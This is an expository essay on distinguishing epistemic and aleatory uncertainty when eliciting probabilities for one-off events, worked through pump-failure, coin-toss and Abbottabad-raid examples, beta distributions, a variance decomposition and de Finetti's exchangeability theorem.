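# Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in the probability of a one-off event, and when to ask experts about a population of similar events

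## Two kinds of uncertainty about a single event

People who plan for floods, earthquakes or military operations often need a probability for something that will happen once or not at all. Past cases rarely determine that probability, so they ask an expert. The expert's uncertainty is usually partly epistemic (from the Greek for knowledge), because she lacks knowledge that somebody could in principle obtain. It may also be partly aleatory (from the Latin *alea*, a die), because the outcome depends on chance. A single probability has to cover both. Statisticians, engineers and philosophers disagree about how fundamental the difference is. In practice, anyone who questions experts must decide whether to ask about the event itself or about how often events of that kind happen.

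The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden involved both kinds of uncertainty, and Fox and Ulkumen (2011) open their analysis with it in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*. President Barack Obama ordered the attack on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, without knowing whether bin Laden was there. He told 60 Minutes (2011) a few days later that it was "still a 55/45 situation". He also knew that the operation could fail even if the intelligence was right. The day before the raid, he had been thinking about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran and about Black Hawk Down, cases in which a president makes his best call "and something goes wrong".

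Fox and Ulkumen class the first doubt as mainly epistemic, because bin Laden either was in the compound or was not, and the president did not know which. They class the second as mainly aleatory, because if the same mission were run several times, it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, depending on the machinery, the troops or the defenders. They add that one question can involve both kinds. The raid could succeed only if bin Laden was there and the operation worked, and someone who judged that such operations usually work might still doubt the assumptions behind that judgement.

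Obama's own account blurs the distinction a little further. One danger he listed was that the building might be rigged with explosives. By the night of the raid, that was already either true or false. A planner counting how often raids go wrong would treat booby traps as chance, while an intelligence officer with some hope of finding out beforehand would treat them as an unknown fact, like bin Laden's whereabouts.

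### The basic terms

Suppose an engineer has to estimate how likely a particular pump is to fail in a particular flood. The failure is a one-off event because it either happens or does not happen on one specified occasion. Let X be 1 if the pump fails and 0 if it does not. Her event probability, written P(X=1), is the single number she gives.

In a large population of similar occasions, with the same kind of pump in the same kind of flood, the pump would fail on some proportion of them, theta. Even if she knew that theta was 0.2, she could not say whether this pump would fail, and that remaining uncertainty is aleatory. In practice she does not know theta either, which might be 0.05 or 0.4, and her uncertainty about it is epistemic.

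O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertain Judgements*, a textbook on obtaining probabilities from experts, draw the same line through a small statistical model. A patient takes a new asthma drug and then blows into a machine that measures how much air she can expel in one second. They write the reading as

y = μ + α + τp + σe

Here μ is the average reading for untreated patients, and α is the average improvement from the drug. The spread between patients is τ, and the spread between repeated readings from one patient is σ. The aleatory uncertainty comes from p and e, which are random draws for the patient and the measurement respectively. The Greek letters stand for fixed quantities that the expert knows imperfectly, so her uncertainty about them is epistemic. A large enough trial would give a precise estimate of α, but it would not show what e will be at the next reading.

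Their second example is closer to the pump. A timber company is thinking of planting a species it has never grown, and asks an expert what yield to expect. If 30% of the trees that would grow on its land would give more than 50 cubic metres of timber, a tree picked at random has a probability of 0.3 of exceeding 50. This uncertainty is aleatory. The expert's uncertainty about the site's average yield is mostly epistemic. Even if 25% of the sites where the species grows average more than 45 cubic metres per tree, O'Hagan and colleagues reject 0.25 as the probability that this site will, because nobody picked it at random. The company knows the site's latitude, altitude, geology and topography, and hired the expert to take these into account. If the company asks her about one tree on the site, she knows neither the distribution of yields there nor where in it this tree will fall, so she faces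 both kinds of uncertainty, as the engineer does with her one pump.

Two definitions of probability are also relevant. A frequency probability is the proportion of times an event occurs in a long run of repetitions. It suits dice and randomly chosen trees, but it does not apply to the average yield of one particular site or to bin Laden's presence in one particular house, because neither repeats. A personal probability is a named person's degree of belief given stated information, and it can express both kinds of uncertainty. Many statisticians call it subjective, but O'Hagan and colleagues dislike that word because it suggests prejudice. Elicitation, the structured process of obtaining experts' judgements as probabilities, is partly meant to keep prejudice out. O'Hagan and colleagues also hold that elicitation in practice always concerns quantities with at least some epistemic uncertainty,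 so an expert always supplies a personal probability, even if she consulted frequencies to reach it.

The White House discussions before the raid show how easily people forget this. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, list the estimates Obama reportedly heard at a meeting in March 2011. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 95%, and the agency's Michael Morell put it at 60%. Most of the others were near 80%, and a few were as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about fifty-fifty. The advisers were all judging the same settled fact, so none of the spread came from randomness. Friedman and Zeckhauser say that Morell's 60% made little sense as *the* probability but was a sensible report of what he believed.

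A choice between two bets can show that a belief about a one-off event has a definite strength. Say you are offered a prize if a certain foreign leader loses office by the end of the year, or the same prize if a marble drawn from an urn of 30 red and 70 black marbles is red. If you prefer the urn, you think the leader's chance of losing office is at most 30%, and if you prefer the other bet, you think it is at least 30%. Somebody could then change the mix of marbles until you no longer cared which bet you held. The share of red marbles at that point is your personal probability that the leader will lose office. This method puts both events on one scale, even though the draw is as close to pure chance as anyone can arrange and the leader's fate is nothing like it.

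### The covered coin

In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), an essay *Scientific American* reprinted from *Nature*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a demonstration with a coin. He asks people for the probability that it will come up heads, and they cheerfully answer 50–50. He then tosses it, takes a quick look, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly give the same answer.

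Before the toss, their uncertainty was aleatory. After it, their uncertainty is epistemic, because no randomness remains and they just don't know how the coin landed. Their probability of heads is still one half because they have learned nothing new. Spiegelhalter knows how the coin landed, so his probability is 0 or 1. He asks for "your" probability of heads because each person's probability depends on what that person knows.

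The same switch happens with a ball that an experimenter has drawn from an urn but not yet shown, as Fox and Ulkumen note. Many people would rather bet before the draw than after it, but this psychological preference is no reason to change the probability. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel's review of advice on assessing earthquake hazards, says that a rational person should have the same attitude to betting on a coin before and after the toss, as long as the result stays hidden. But looking under the hand that covers the coin can settle the question only after the toss.

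Spiegelhalter sometimes does the demonstration with a two-headed coin, to show his audience that even their first 50–50 rested on trust in him. Their first answer was never purely aleatory, because it included a doubt about the coin that nobody had thought to raise. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, consider a coin that may not be fair. They write that, for somebody who cares about a single toss, the doubt about the coin and the doubt about the toss combine into uncertainty about one event, and the distinction may be moot. Without some way of combining them, one can only discuss the outcome by assuming a given chance of heads, which is not enough for a person who has to bet on the toss.

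### Whether the line lies in the world or in the model

The coin example does not settle the harder question of whether the uncertainty before the toss was a feature of the coin or, like the uncertainty after the toss, belonged to the people watching.

Recent writing on engineering risk often takes the first view. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, define aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study. It comes from real variation in materials, dimensions and loads, and collecting more data doesn't change it. They treat epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. An engineer estimating wind loads on a building has both kinds, because the wind varies and she knows its statistics only from a limited record. Li and colleagues warn that blending the two can bias an analysis. Kutej and Rass (2026), in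 their review *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, also describe aleatory uncertainty as objective and independent of what the analyst knows, and epistemic uncertainty as subjective.

Pumps do vary in whether they fail in floods, whatever anyone believes about them. But variation across a population does not show that the outcome for any one member was undetermined. An engineer who could measure the wear on each bearing and the silt in each inlet might correctly predict whether most of the pumps will fail. Much of the "irreducible" variation would then turn out to be missing information, irreducible only for someone who described the pumps just by type and flood.

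It is also hard to say what an objective chance of one failure would consist of. Spiegelhalter finds it unrealistic to define it as a frequency over infinitely many repetitions of essentially identical situations. It could instead be a propensity, meaning a true underlying tendency for this event to occur in this setting, but he thinks that is practically impossible to verify. He makes an exception for the subatomic world, where the mathematics indicates that causeless events happen with fixed probabilities. He also allows that roulette wheels, shuffled cards, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes behave regularly enough for people to speak of "the" probability. Risk analysis and catastrophe models, where the pump would belong, are not among these exceptions.

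Bruno de Finetti, the Italian actuary who worked out much of the theory of personal probability, rejected objective probability entirely. He wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and grouped belief in objective probability with belief in phlogiston, the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. People often misread the slogan. *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* (Costa, 2026) explains that de Finetti denied that probabilities are properties of things, as masses and temperatures are. He did not deny that people have degrees of belief, or that those degrees must obey the rules of probability to be coherent. Costa therefore objects to Spiegelhalter's conclusion that it is useful to act as if probability existed, since this treats as a convenient fiction what de Finetti considered a logic.

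One can accept much of this without denying that chance exists. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, a paper about arguments in theoretical physics, imagines a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. If the program calculates the 10,000th binary digit of pi, the answer is fixed and the user's uncertainty is epistemic. If it draws on a physical source of randomness, the uncertainty is aleatory. In either case, a user who cannot see inside the program has to predict its output, and a degree of belief describes her uncertainty. If she knows that the random version prints 1 with a long-run frequency f, and knows nothing that sets the next run apart from the others, her degree of belief that it will print 1 next time must equal f. Personal probabilities can therefore incorporate any known chances, without a separate kind of number for them. Fowlie's claim is weaker than de Finetti's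 and easier to defend, because it holds whether or not anything in the world is random.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) take a more practical position in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural safety. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The label then reflects a decision about the analysis, so two competent engineers with different budgets could label uncertainty about the same bearing wear differently without either being wrong.

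Earthquakes provide the best evidence for this position. Earthquakes in the eastern United States can be modelled as occurring at random, at a constant average rate, throughout a zone, or as arising from a number of assumed faults, each with an uncertain location, orientation and state of stress. The National Academies panel observed that, because so little is known about the faults, both models give about the same total uncertainty and about the same mean hazard. But far more of the uncertainty counts as epistemic in the fault model, so the curves that display epistemic uncertainty, including the median curve, differ greatly between the two. A builder who designs to the median could therefore end up with a different building because of a modelling choice that the panel called essentially arbitrary. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty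 is fundamentally epistemic. The committee whose advice it was reviewing had already conceded that the division was "somewhat arbitrary".

Anyone who puts a question to an expert has to use a model to draw the line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty, because they can't look up how much randomness the earth's crust really contains. People who believe in real chance may still be right that one of the two models must be nearer the truth, and that some definite amount of randomness remains in the crust whether or not seismologists can measure it.

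People sometimes confuse this dispute with a separate one about how to express ignorance. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues that the prominence of probability theory has blurred the difference between variability and lack of information, and disputes the Bayesian claim that a single probability distribution can model either. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004), by contrast, argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. People on either side of this second dispute could still agree on what is random.

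### What to settle before asking, and what to leave open

An answer to the engineer's question means little until two things are specified. One is the information the answer is based on. A probability of 0.2 that the pump fails is one person's judgment on a particular date, given the records she has seen. A colleague who has read last week's inspection report may reasonably say 0.6, and the difference doesn't mean that either of them judged badly.

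The other is the model, meaning which occasions count as similar, what stays the same across them, and what varies. For example, if the question specifies a flood with two metres of water at the pump house, depth is fixed, and theta is the share of failures in two-metre floods. If it says only "a flood", depth varies from one occasion to the next, and its effect is part of the aleatory uncertainty. If it says "the flood now coming down the river", the depth is a fact that a gauge upstream might soon reveal, and most people would call the uncertainty about it epistemic. Two experts who make different choices here without saying so are answering different questions, and averaging their numbers does not fix this. The National Academies panel made a similar point on a larger scale, saying that analysts should make clear why they chose their type of model if the distinction is to have any influence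 on decisions.

The questions of whether chance is real and whether the world is deterministic can stay open. Despite his doubts, Spiegelhalter thinks that in everyday affairs people perhaps do not have to decide whether objective chances exist. He relies on a theorem of de Finetti's about exchangeable events, which are events whose order makes no difference to a person's probabilities. Someone who judges events exchangeable may reason as if each had the same unknown chance of occurring, whether or not she believes objective chances exist.

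Analysts can often leave the labels undecided too. The panel noted that those who need only the mean hazard do not have to sort each component into epistemic or aleatory, provided that they leave none out. Where the right label is in doubt, analysts can change it and check whether the results change. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States did this in a study of reactor safety modelling, where some inputs were hard to label, to test whether the study's insights held under alternative labellings. If the advice to the decision maker stays the same, the labels can be settled later. They sometimes have to be settled sooner when several events are at stake, because, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen point out, epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent on one another. For example, two pumps of the same doubtful design may well fail together.

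## How one probability takes in both kinds

When the question concerns only one pump, the engineer can get her event probability by averaging over the values theta might have. Suppose she knows that this model once had a faulty shaft seal, but not whether the manufacturer cured the fault before building the pumps now in service. She believes that 10% of such pumps fail in such floods if it did, and 60% if it did not. Her probability that the manufacturer cured the fault is 0.6.

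### Averaging over the proportion

The law of total probability lets her break a probability into cases, as long as exactly one of them must hold. Here there are two:

P(X=1) = P(X=1 | theta=0.1) × P(theta=0.1) + P(X=1 | theta=0.6) × P(theta=0.6)

The upright bar means "given that". She now puts 0.1 for the probability of failure given that theta is 0.1, and 0.6 for the probability given that theta is 0.6:

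P(X=1) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.3

Her probability that this pump will fail is 0.3, which is the mean, or expectation, of her distribution for theta, written E[theta]. It is not an estimate of how often these pumps fail, because she is certain that theta is either 0.1 or 0.6.

Only one step in that calculation was more than arithmetic. When the engineer put 0.1 for the probability given that theta is 0.1, she assumed that if she knew theta, her probability for this occasion would be theta. If she had seen a crack in this pump's casing, the assumption would not hold, because her probability of failure would be higher than 0.1 even after learning that only 10% of such pumps fail. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, builds the assumption into his definitions by using a "definitive" number, one that you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. The engineer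 also needs a reason to treat this pump as one of a population with a common theta, which is a matter of exchangeability.

Usually theta could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The engineer can then describe her beliefs with a density g(theta), a curve whose area over any interval is her probability that theta lies there. Cut the range into thin strips. The strip at theta has probability g(theta) dtheta, and if theta does lie there, the pump fails with probability theta. Multiplying the two and adding up the strips from 0 to 1 gives

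P(X=1) = ∫ theta g(theta) dtheta = E[theta]

*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (Wilson, Farrow and colleagues, 2023) uses this identity in a method for combining experts' judgements, and applies the method to a pump that may fail in a flash flood.

The first theta in the integral is easy to leave out. *The Ap distribution*, a LessWrong post about the physicist E. T. Jaynes's version of the idea, described the step as integrating over one's probabilities for the different values. A commenter explained that such an integral always equals 1 and that one needs the mean instead. Using the median is another mistake. Howard says that logical consistency requires the mean, and in the seal example the median is 0.1, a third of the right answer.

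The engineer may also doubt her own distribution. Suppose two colleagues have persuaded her to consider two distributions for theta, with means 0.2 and 0.4, and she gives each a weight of one half. Her event probability is again 0.3. If she doubts the weights, she can average over those too and still end up with one number. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, regarded this collapse as an argument against second-order probabilities. He wanted some way to mark which of his opinions he was sure of, and Max Woodbury pointed out to him that a probability for a probability averages out to a "composite" one. That is a fair objection when the second-order probability describes a person's doubts about her own opinions. But theta is a share of pumps that somebody could in principle count, and for a single pump the engineer needs one probability, which the averaging gives her.

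### Four beliefs with a mean of 0.3

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a proportion with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where a and b are positive numbers. Its density is proportional to

theta^(a−1) × (1−theta)^(b−1)

and its mean is a/(a+b). Raising a relative to b moves the distribution towards 1. Raising both in the same ratio keeps the mean where it is and makes the distribution narrower, since the variance is m(1−m)/(a+b+1), where m is the mean.

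Beta(1,1) is flat, meaning every value of theta is equally plausible. Someone who starts with this prior and then sees k failures in n floods should hold Beta(k+1, n−k+1), whose mean is (k+1)/(n+2). This mean is known as Laplace's Rule of Succession (Stigler, 2024, *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*). The rule gives a rough way to read an expert's a and b as a record of past cases, even when she has no such record and the numbers only describe her judgement.

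Here are four things the engineer might believe, each of which gives an event probability of 0.3:

- She knows that theta is 0.3. Nothing is left to average over.
- She holds Beta(30,70), with mean 30/100. She would hold this if she had started from the flat distribution and seen 29 failures in 98 floods. She is about 95% sure that theta lies between 0.21 and 0.39.
- She holds Beta(3,7), with mean 3/10. This corresponds to 2 failures in 8 floods, and her 95% range runs from about 0.07 to 0.60.
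- She thinks theta is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7. Perhaps all these pumps have the same control box, and she doesn't know whether it is watertight. If it isn't, every one of them will stop when the water reaches it.

Savage illustrates the all-or-nothing belief with a coin. A person may be sure that her probability of heads on the first toss of a penny is one half, and yet be convinced that it is a trick penny that always falls heads or always falls tails. She is in the same position as someone guessing how a coin has landed when it is hidden under a hand.

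### Dividing the variance

The four beliefs differ in how much of the uncertainty is epistemic, and variance gives one way to measure it. Write p for P(X=1). Because X is either 0 or 1, X² is the same as X, so

Var(X) = E[X²] − (E[X])² = p − p² = p(1−p)

With p at 0.3 this comes to 0.21. By the same argument, if the engineer knew theta, the variance of the outcome would be theta(1−theta). She doesn't know it, so she takes the mean over her distribution:

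E[theta(1−theta)] = E[theta] − E[theta²] = p − E[theta²]

The variance of theta itself is

Var(theta) = E[theta²] − p²

When she adds these two lines, E[theta²] cancels and leaves p − p². Therefore

p(1−p) = E[theta(1−theta)] + Var(theta)

The aleatory part, E[theta(1−theta)], is the variance she expects to remain after she learns theta. The epistemic part, Var(theta), comes from her not knowing theta.

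| Belief about theta | P(X=1) | Aleatory part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Beta(30,70) | 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| Beta(3,7) | 0.3 | 0.191 | 0.019 | 0.21 |
| 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

An engineer with a Beta(3,7) distribution for theta puts it somewhere between 0.07 and 0.60, so she hardly knows how often these pumps fail. Yet if she learned theta, she would still expect about nine tenths of the variance to remain, because a single yes-or-no outcome is hard to predict even from a known proportion. The epistemic part becomes large only when she gives substantial weight to values of theta that are far apart, as in the control-box case.

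Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, derive the same split for programs that sort cases into classes and give it a practical meaning. Suppose the engineer's penalty is the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome. If she forecasts 0.3, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, the total variance. If she learns theta first and forecasts that value, her expected penalty falls by the epistemic part, leaving the aleatory part. In the seal example, finding out whether the manufacturer fixed the fault would cut her expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.15.

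Entropy, a measure of unpredictability from information theory, can be used instead of variance, and Sale and colleagues say it is the usual choice in their field. It also divides into two parts, but in slightly different proportions. For Beta(3,7), the epistemic share is about 8% by entropy and 9% by variance. Sale and colleagues prefer variance partly because its epistemic part stays the same when a distribution for theta shifts up or down without changing width, whereas the epistemic part of entropy changes. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) also presents the variance split as an alternative to entropy. An engineer who reports that "9% of the uncertainty is epistemic" should therefore name her measure as well as her population.

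The split applies to the variance and not to the probability. Nobody can divide 0.3 into, say, 0.2 for chance and 0.1 for ignorance.

### Betting on one pump

Suppose somebody offers the engineer a ticket that pays £100 if the pump fails. Under each of the four beliefs, she has a 0.3 probability of getting £100 and a 0.7 probability of getting nothing, so the whole distribution of payoffs is the same, not just the £30 average. A cautious person and a keen gambler might pay different prices for the ticket, but neither has a reason, based on the payoffs, to pay more under one belief than under another.

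Stigler calls this "a wonderful mathematical fact", and adds that it fails as soon as there is more than one trial. He imagines a large jar of coins. The coins may all be fair, or they may all be biased, some towards heads and some towards tails, with an average chance of heads of one half. If you pick a coin at random and toss it once, you can't tell from the result which kind of jar you have. Even if you put the coin back and repeated this thousands of times, either kind of jar would give heads about half the time, as long as you never knowingly tossed the same coin twice.

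Howard applies the point to decisions, using failures at nuclear power plants as his example. Anyone who must decide without getting further information should use the mean of the distribution. It also follows that an event probability alone doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatory. If an expert answers 0.3, the epistemic part of the variance could be anything from 0 to 0.21.

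Not everyone accepts that only the mean should matter. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2018), written for a handbook of rationality, opens with two urns of black and white balls. You have counted the balls in one urn, and half are black, but you know nothing about the mix in the other. Many people give a probability of one half for drawing black from either urn but would still rather bet on the one they have counted. The survey describes a large literature that uses such examples to question the standard Bayesian account of belief and decision.

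People may be entitled to that preference, but they can't express it by adjusting the probability. Say the engineer dislikes betting on pumps she knows little about. She would swap a bet on failure for a bet on drawing a red marble from an urn with 25% red marbles, and a bet on survival for the same bet on an urn with 65% red. These figures can't both be her probabilities, because the pump must either fail or survive and they add up to only 90%. She would be clearer if she gave 0.3 as the probability of failure and mentioned her dislike separately.

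A more common mistake is to add an allowance for uncertainty about theta to a probability that already includes it. For example, an engineer who holds Beta(3,7) gives 0.3 as the probability that a pump will fail. An analyst, being careful because she is unsure of theta, replaces 0.3 with 0.55, the value that she is 95% sure theta does not exceed. If a failure would cost £100,000 and a standby pump costs £40,000 to hire, the expected loss without the standby is £30,000 using her probability and £55,000 using his. He therefore hires the standby, but only because he has counted her uncertainty twice. The average that produced 0.3 already gave both high and low values of theta their proper weight, while his allowance ignores the low ones. If he had been asked for the probability that the pump would survive, the same kind of caution would have raised that probability instead, and so lowered the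 probability of failure.

The owner may have good reasons to hire the standby anyway. For instance, a £100,000 loss might bankrupt her. That is a reason to count the loss as worse, but it doesn't make the pump more likely to fail.

Sometimes an analyst is right to adjust an expert's number because it is not yet an event probability. If the engineer in the seal example says "about 10% of these pumps fail", she has given her most likely value for theta and left out the 0.4 probability that the fault is still there. Adjusting 0.1 to 0.3 accounts for that possibility. An analyst may also think that an expert has overlooked something, such as silt in the inlets. He should then work out how the silt changes the distribution for theta. The mean may change a lot or hardly at all. Before adjusting the number, he needs to know whether the expert gave a probability for this failure or an estimate of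 how often such pumps fail.

### The same number from ignorance and from experience

Many people still feel that 0.3 from somebody who has seen 98 floods cannot be the same judgement as 0.3 from somebody who has seen eight. The philosopher Karl Popper published an extreme form of this objection in 1958, under the name "the paradox of ideal evidence". In Stigler's account of it, a person who knows nothing in particular about a penny gives heads on some future toss a probability of one half. The person then receives a report on a million tosses of that penny, in which heads came up 500,000 times, give or take 20, and the probability is still one half. Popper concluded that, on the subjective theory, this evidence must be irrelevant to the toss, and that a theory with such a result could not be measuring rational belief.

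Savage wrote to Popper in March 1958 that he saw no paradox. One may give heads a probability of one half because one has no reason to prefer either side, or because a tremendous amount of evidence shows that there is no reason to. These two states of knowledge lead to different probabilities for two heads in a row. Someone who has the report should give a probability of very nearly 1/4. Someone without it should not, and if her distribution for theta, the coin's chance of heads, is flat, her answer should be 1/3. Popper replied that physics needs an objective theory of probability, but he did not address this argument. He reprinted the paper the next year, essentially unchanged.

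Stigler argues that Popper was attacking a Bayesian who keeps only the mean of the distribution and discards the rest, and that seems right. Popper was also right that a probability of one half doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. But that would be a problem only if the probability had to show this, and it doesn't have to for a bet on one toss.

The engineer who has seen 98 floods and the one who has seen eight both give this pump a 0.3 probability of failing in this flood. Each should therefore regard odds of 7 to 3 against failure as fair, and neither has an advantage in a single bet at those odds. They disagree about theta, so they also disagree about what several pumps would do and how much one more flood should change their minds. A client who hears only "0.3" from each must ask about their records, or about theta, to find out which engineer has seen more floods.

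## When other occasions count as exchangeable with this one

The engineer's averaging assumed that this pump belongs to a population with a common theta. Real pumps differ in age, wear and position, so she needs a reason to treat the others as evidence about this one. De Finetti found that a symmetry in her own beliefs is enough. She doesn't have to show that the pumps are alike, as long as she has no reason to distinguish between them when she assigns probabilities.

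### Beliefs that ignore the order

Philip Dawid, in *On Individual Risk* (2018), explains exchangeability with seven tosses of a coin. Suppose you have a probability for every possible sequence of results. If the order makes no difference to you, you will give the same probability to all 35 sequences with four heads and three tails, such as HHTTHTH and HTHHTHT. If you do this for every number of heads, the tosses are exchangeable for you. They would not be if you thought the coin was wearing out and landing heads more and more often, because you would give a higher probability to sequences whose heads come late.

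*Modelling*, a chapter of Bernardo and Smith's (2000) textbook on Bayesian theory, defines events as exchangeable for a person who considers their labels uninformative. She gives every event the same probability, every pair of events the same joint probabilities, and so on for larger groups.

Exchangeable events need not be independent. Two tosses are independent for you if learning the result of one would leave your probability for the other unchanged. Bernardo and Smith point out that someone who treats a sequence of tosses as independent can therefore learn nothing about later tosses from earlier ones. Dawid imagines a coin that has come up heads 75 times in 100 tosses. Before seeing those results, you might have put the probability of heads on the 101st toss near 0.5, and after seeing them you might well put it nearer 0.75. If so, the tosses were not independent for you, but they may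 still have been exchangeable.

A small calculation shows how this is possible. If you start from a flat distribution for the coin's long-run share of heads and apply Laplace's rule, (heads+1)/(tosses+2), before each toss, the three sequences with two heads and one tail have these probabilities:

- HHT: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- HTH: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12
- THH: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12

The result of each toss changes the probabilities for the next, so the tosses are not independent, yet all three orders are equally probable. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, the same rule gives a probability of 76/102, or about 0.75, for heads on the next toss.

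Exchangeability also requires less than frequentists do. Before using a long-run frequency as the probability for a single toss, a frequentist wants the tosses to be "repeated trials of the same phenomenon under identical conditions", alike in every relevant respect. Dawid contrasts this with a large group of students about to sit an examination. You know that some are much abler than others, but if you can't tell which, you may reasonably treat their results as exchangeable. Similarly, the engineer may know that a fifth of the pumps have worn bearings and still judge them exchangeable, provided she doesn't know which ones do.

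Statisticians have sometimes confused being exchangeable with being identical. In 1972 Oscar Kempthorne questioned a model that treated schools as exchangeable, because records showed that schools differ widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls him "completely wrong" to think that exchangeable meant identical. But Kempthorne was partly right, because the schools may not be exchangeable for somebody who has read the records and can tell them apart.

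### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose the engineer can imagine an endless sequence of similar occasions, and judges every finite stretch of it exchangeable. De Finetti proved that there is then exactly one distribution for theta, with density g(theta), that reproduces all her probabilities. For any n occasions,

P(X1=x1, …, Xn=xn) = ∫ theta^k (1−theta)^(n−k) g(theta) dtheta

Each x is 1 for a failure or 0 for a survival, k is the number of failures, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. If theta can take only a few values, as in the seal example, a weighted sum replaces the integral. Her probabilities are the same as if somebody had drawn a value of theta from g and each pump had then failed independently with probability theta. For a single pump, the formula for the probability of failure reduces to P(X=1) = E[theta].

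The idea behind the proof that Bernardo and Smith follow is to suppose that the engineer considers N occasions and learns that the pump fails on exactly M of them. Since the order makes no difference to her, every arrangement of the M failures is equally probable. The first few occasions are then like balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, M of them marked "failure". If N is very large, this is almost the same as drawing with replacement, where the draws are independent and each has probability M/N of being a failure. As N grows without limit, M/N tends to theta, and g is her distribution for theta.

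Dawid concludes that the engineer must be certain that the share of failures would settle to some limit as the number of occasions grew. Dawid also concludes that if she learned the limit, she would have to use it as her probability of failure on each occasion and treat the occasions as independent. So anyone who judges an endless sequence exchangeable must act as if it had an unknown underlying proportion. The second conclusion justifies the one step in the seal calculation that was more than arithmetic.

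Bernardo and Smith value the theorem because statisticians usually start from a model with "unknown parameters" and seldom explain what those are. If a person's beliefs are exchangeable, theta is the frequency she would expect to see in a very long run. Two engineers may have different distributions for theta and still agree on what they would do if they learned its value. The theorem doesn't determine which distribution either of them should hold, and it can't guarantee that real pumps will behave as they expect. An engineer may be certain that the frequency of failures will settle to a limit and be wrong.

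An engineer who judges results exchangeable may not realise that she must also ignore their order. A commenter on Gelman's blog compared two strings of 24 results, each containing twelve 1s, which were scattered in one string and consecutive in the other. Someone who judges the results exchangeable must give the same probability for the next result after either string. Suppose a pump survived three floods, failed in the next twelve, then survived nine. An engineer who began with a flat distribution would have to put its probability of failing in the next flood at 13/26, or one half. Most engineers would suspect that somebody had repaired it before the last nine floods. If she had not considered that possibility beforehand, she would have to abandon her original probabilities to take it into account. The commenter thought this sensible, but pointed out that it breaks the Bayesian rules for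 learning from evidence.

### Small populations

Any real set of pumps is finite, and de Finetti's theorem can fail for a finite set. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, use the example of an urn with two balls, marked 0 and 1. Drawing both at random without replacement gives either 0 then 1 or 1 then 0, each with probability one half. Swapping the order doesn't change the probabilities, so the draws are exchangeable.

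De Finetti's formula doesn't hold here. The probability of drawing two 1s is zero, so the formula would require E[theta²] to be 0, which is possible only if theta is certain to be 0. The probability of drawing two 0s is also zero, so the formula would also require E[(1−theta)²] to be 0, which is possible only if theta is certain to be 1. No distribution for theta can meet both requirements.

De Finetti's formula can't describe the urn, because drawing one result makes the same result less likely on the second draw. Under the formula, the probability that two events both happen is E[theta²], which exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by the variance of theta. A variance can't be negative, so one event can never make another less probable. In the urn, the probability of two 1s is 0, but the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4. An engineer would be in this position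 if she knew that exactly one of two pumps in a store had a defective seal. Kerns and Székely add that even a slight negative correlation limits how long an exchangeable sequence can be. With a correlation of −0.01, it can't run much beyond 100 events.

In larger populations, the failure of independence soon becomes negligible. If 3 pumps out of 10 are defective and the engineer picks two at random, the probability that both are defective is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 0.067. Treating the picks as independent would give 0.09. If 300 out of 1,000 are defective, the probability is about 0.0898, so 0.09 is close enough for almost any purpose.

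In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman put a limit on the error. If k yes/no events come from a larger exchangeable set of n, some distribution for theta reproduces the person's probabilities for those k events to within a distance of 4k/n. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, define this distance as twice the largest gap between the true and approximate probabilities of any event. For five pumps out of 1,000, the limit is 0.02, so no probability concerning those five is wrong by more than 0.01. For both balls in the two-ball urn, the limit is 4, which guarantees nothing because the distance can never exceed 2.

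None of this affects the probability for a single pump. If the engineer learned that exactly 300 of 1,000 pumps would fail in this flood, and had no reason to single this one out, her probability for it would be exactly 0.3. Even in the two-ball urn, the first ball has a probability of one half of being marked 1, which is the share of balls marked 1. In a small population, though, several outcomes are no longer independent once theta is known.

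### What the expert knows about this case

If an engineer considers 1,000 pumps exchangeable and then sees a crack in the casing of one, that pump is no longer exchangeable with the others for her. Her estimate of the overall share that will fail may hardly change, but she can no longer use that share as her probability that the cracked pump will fail.

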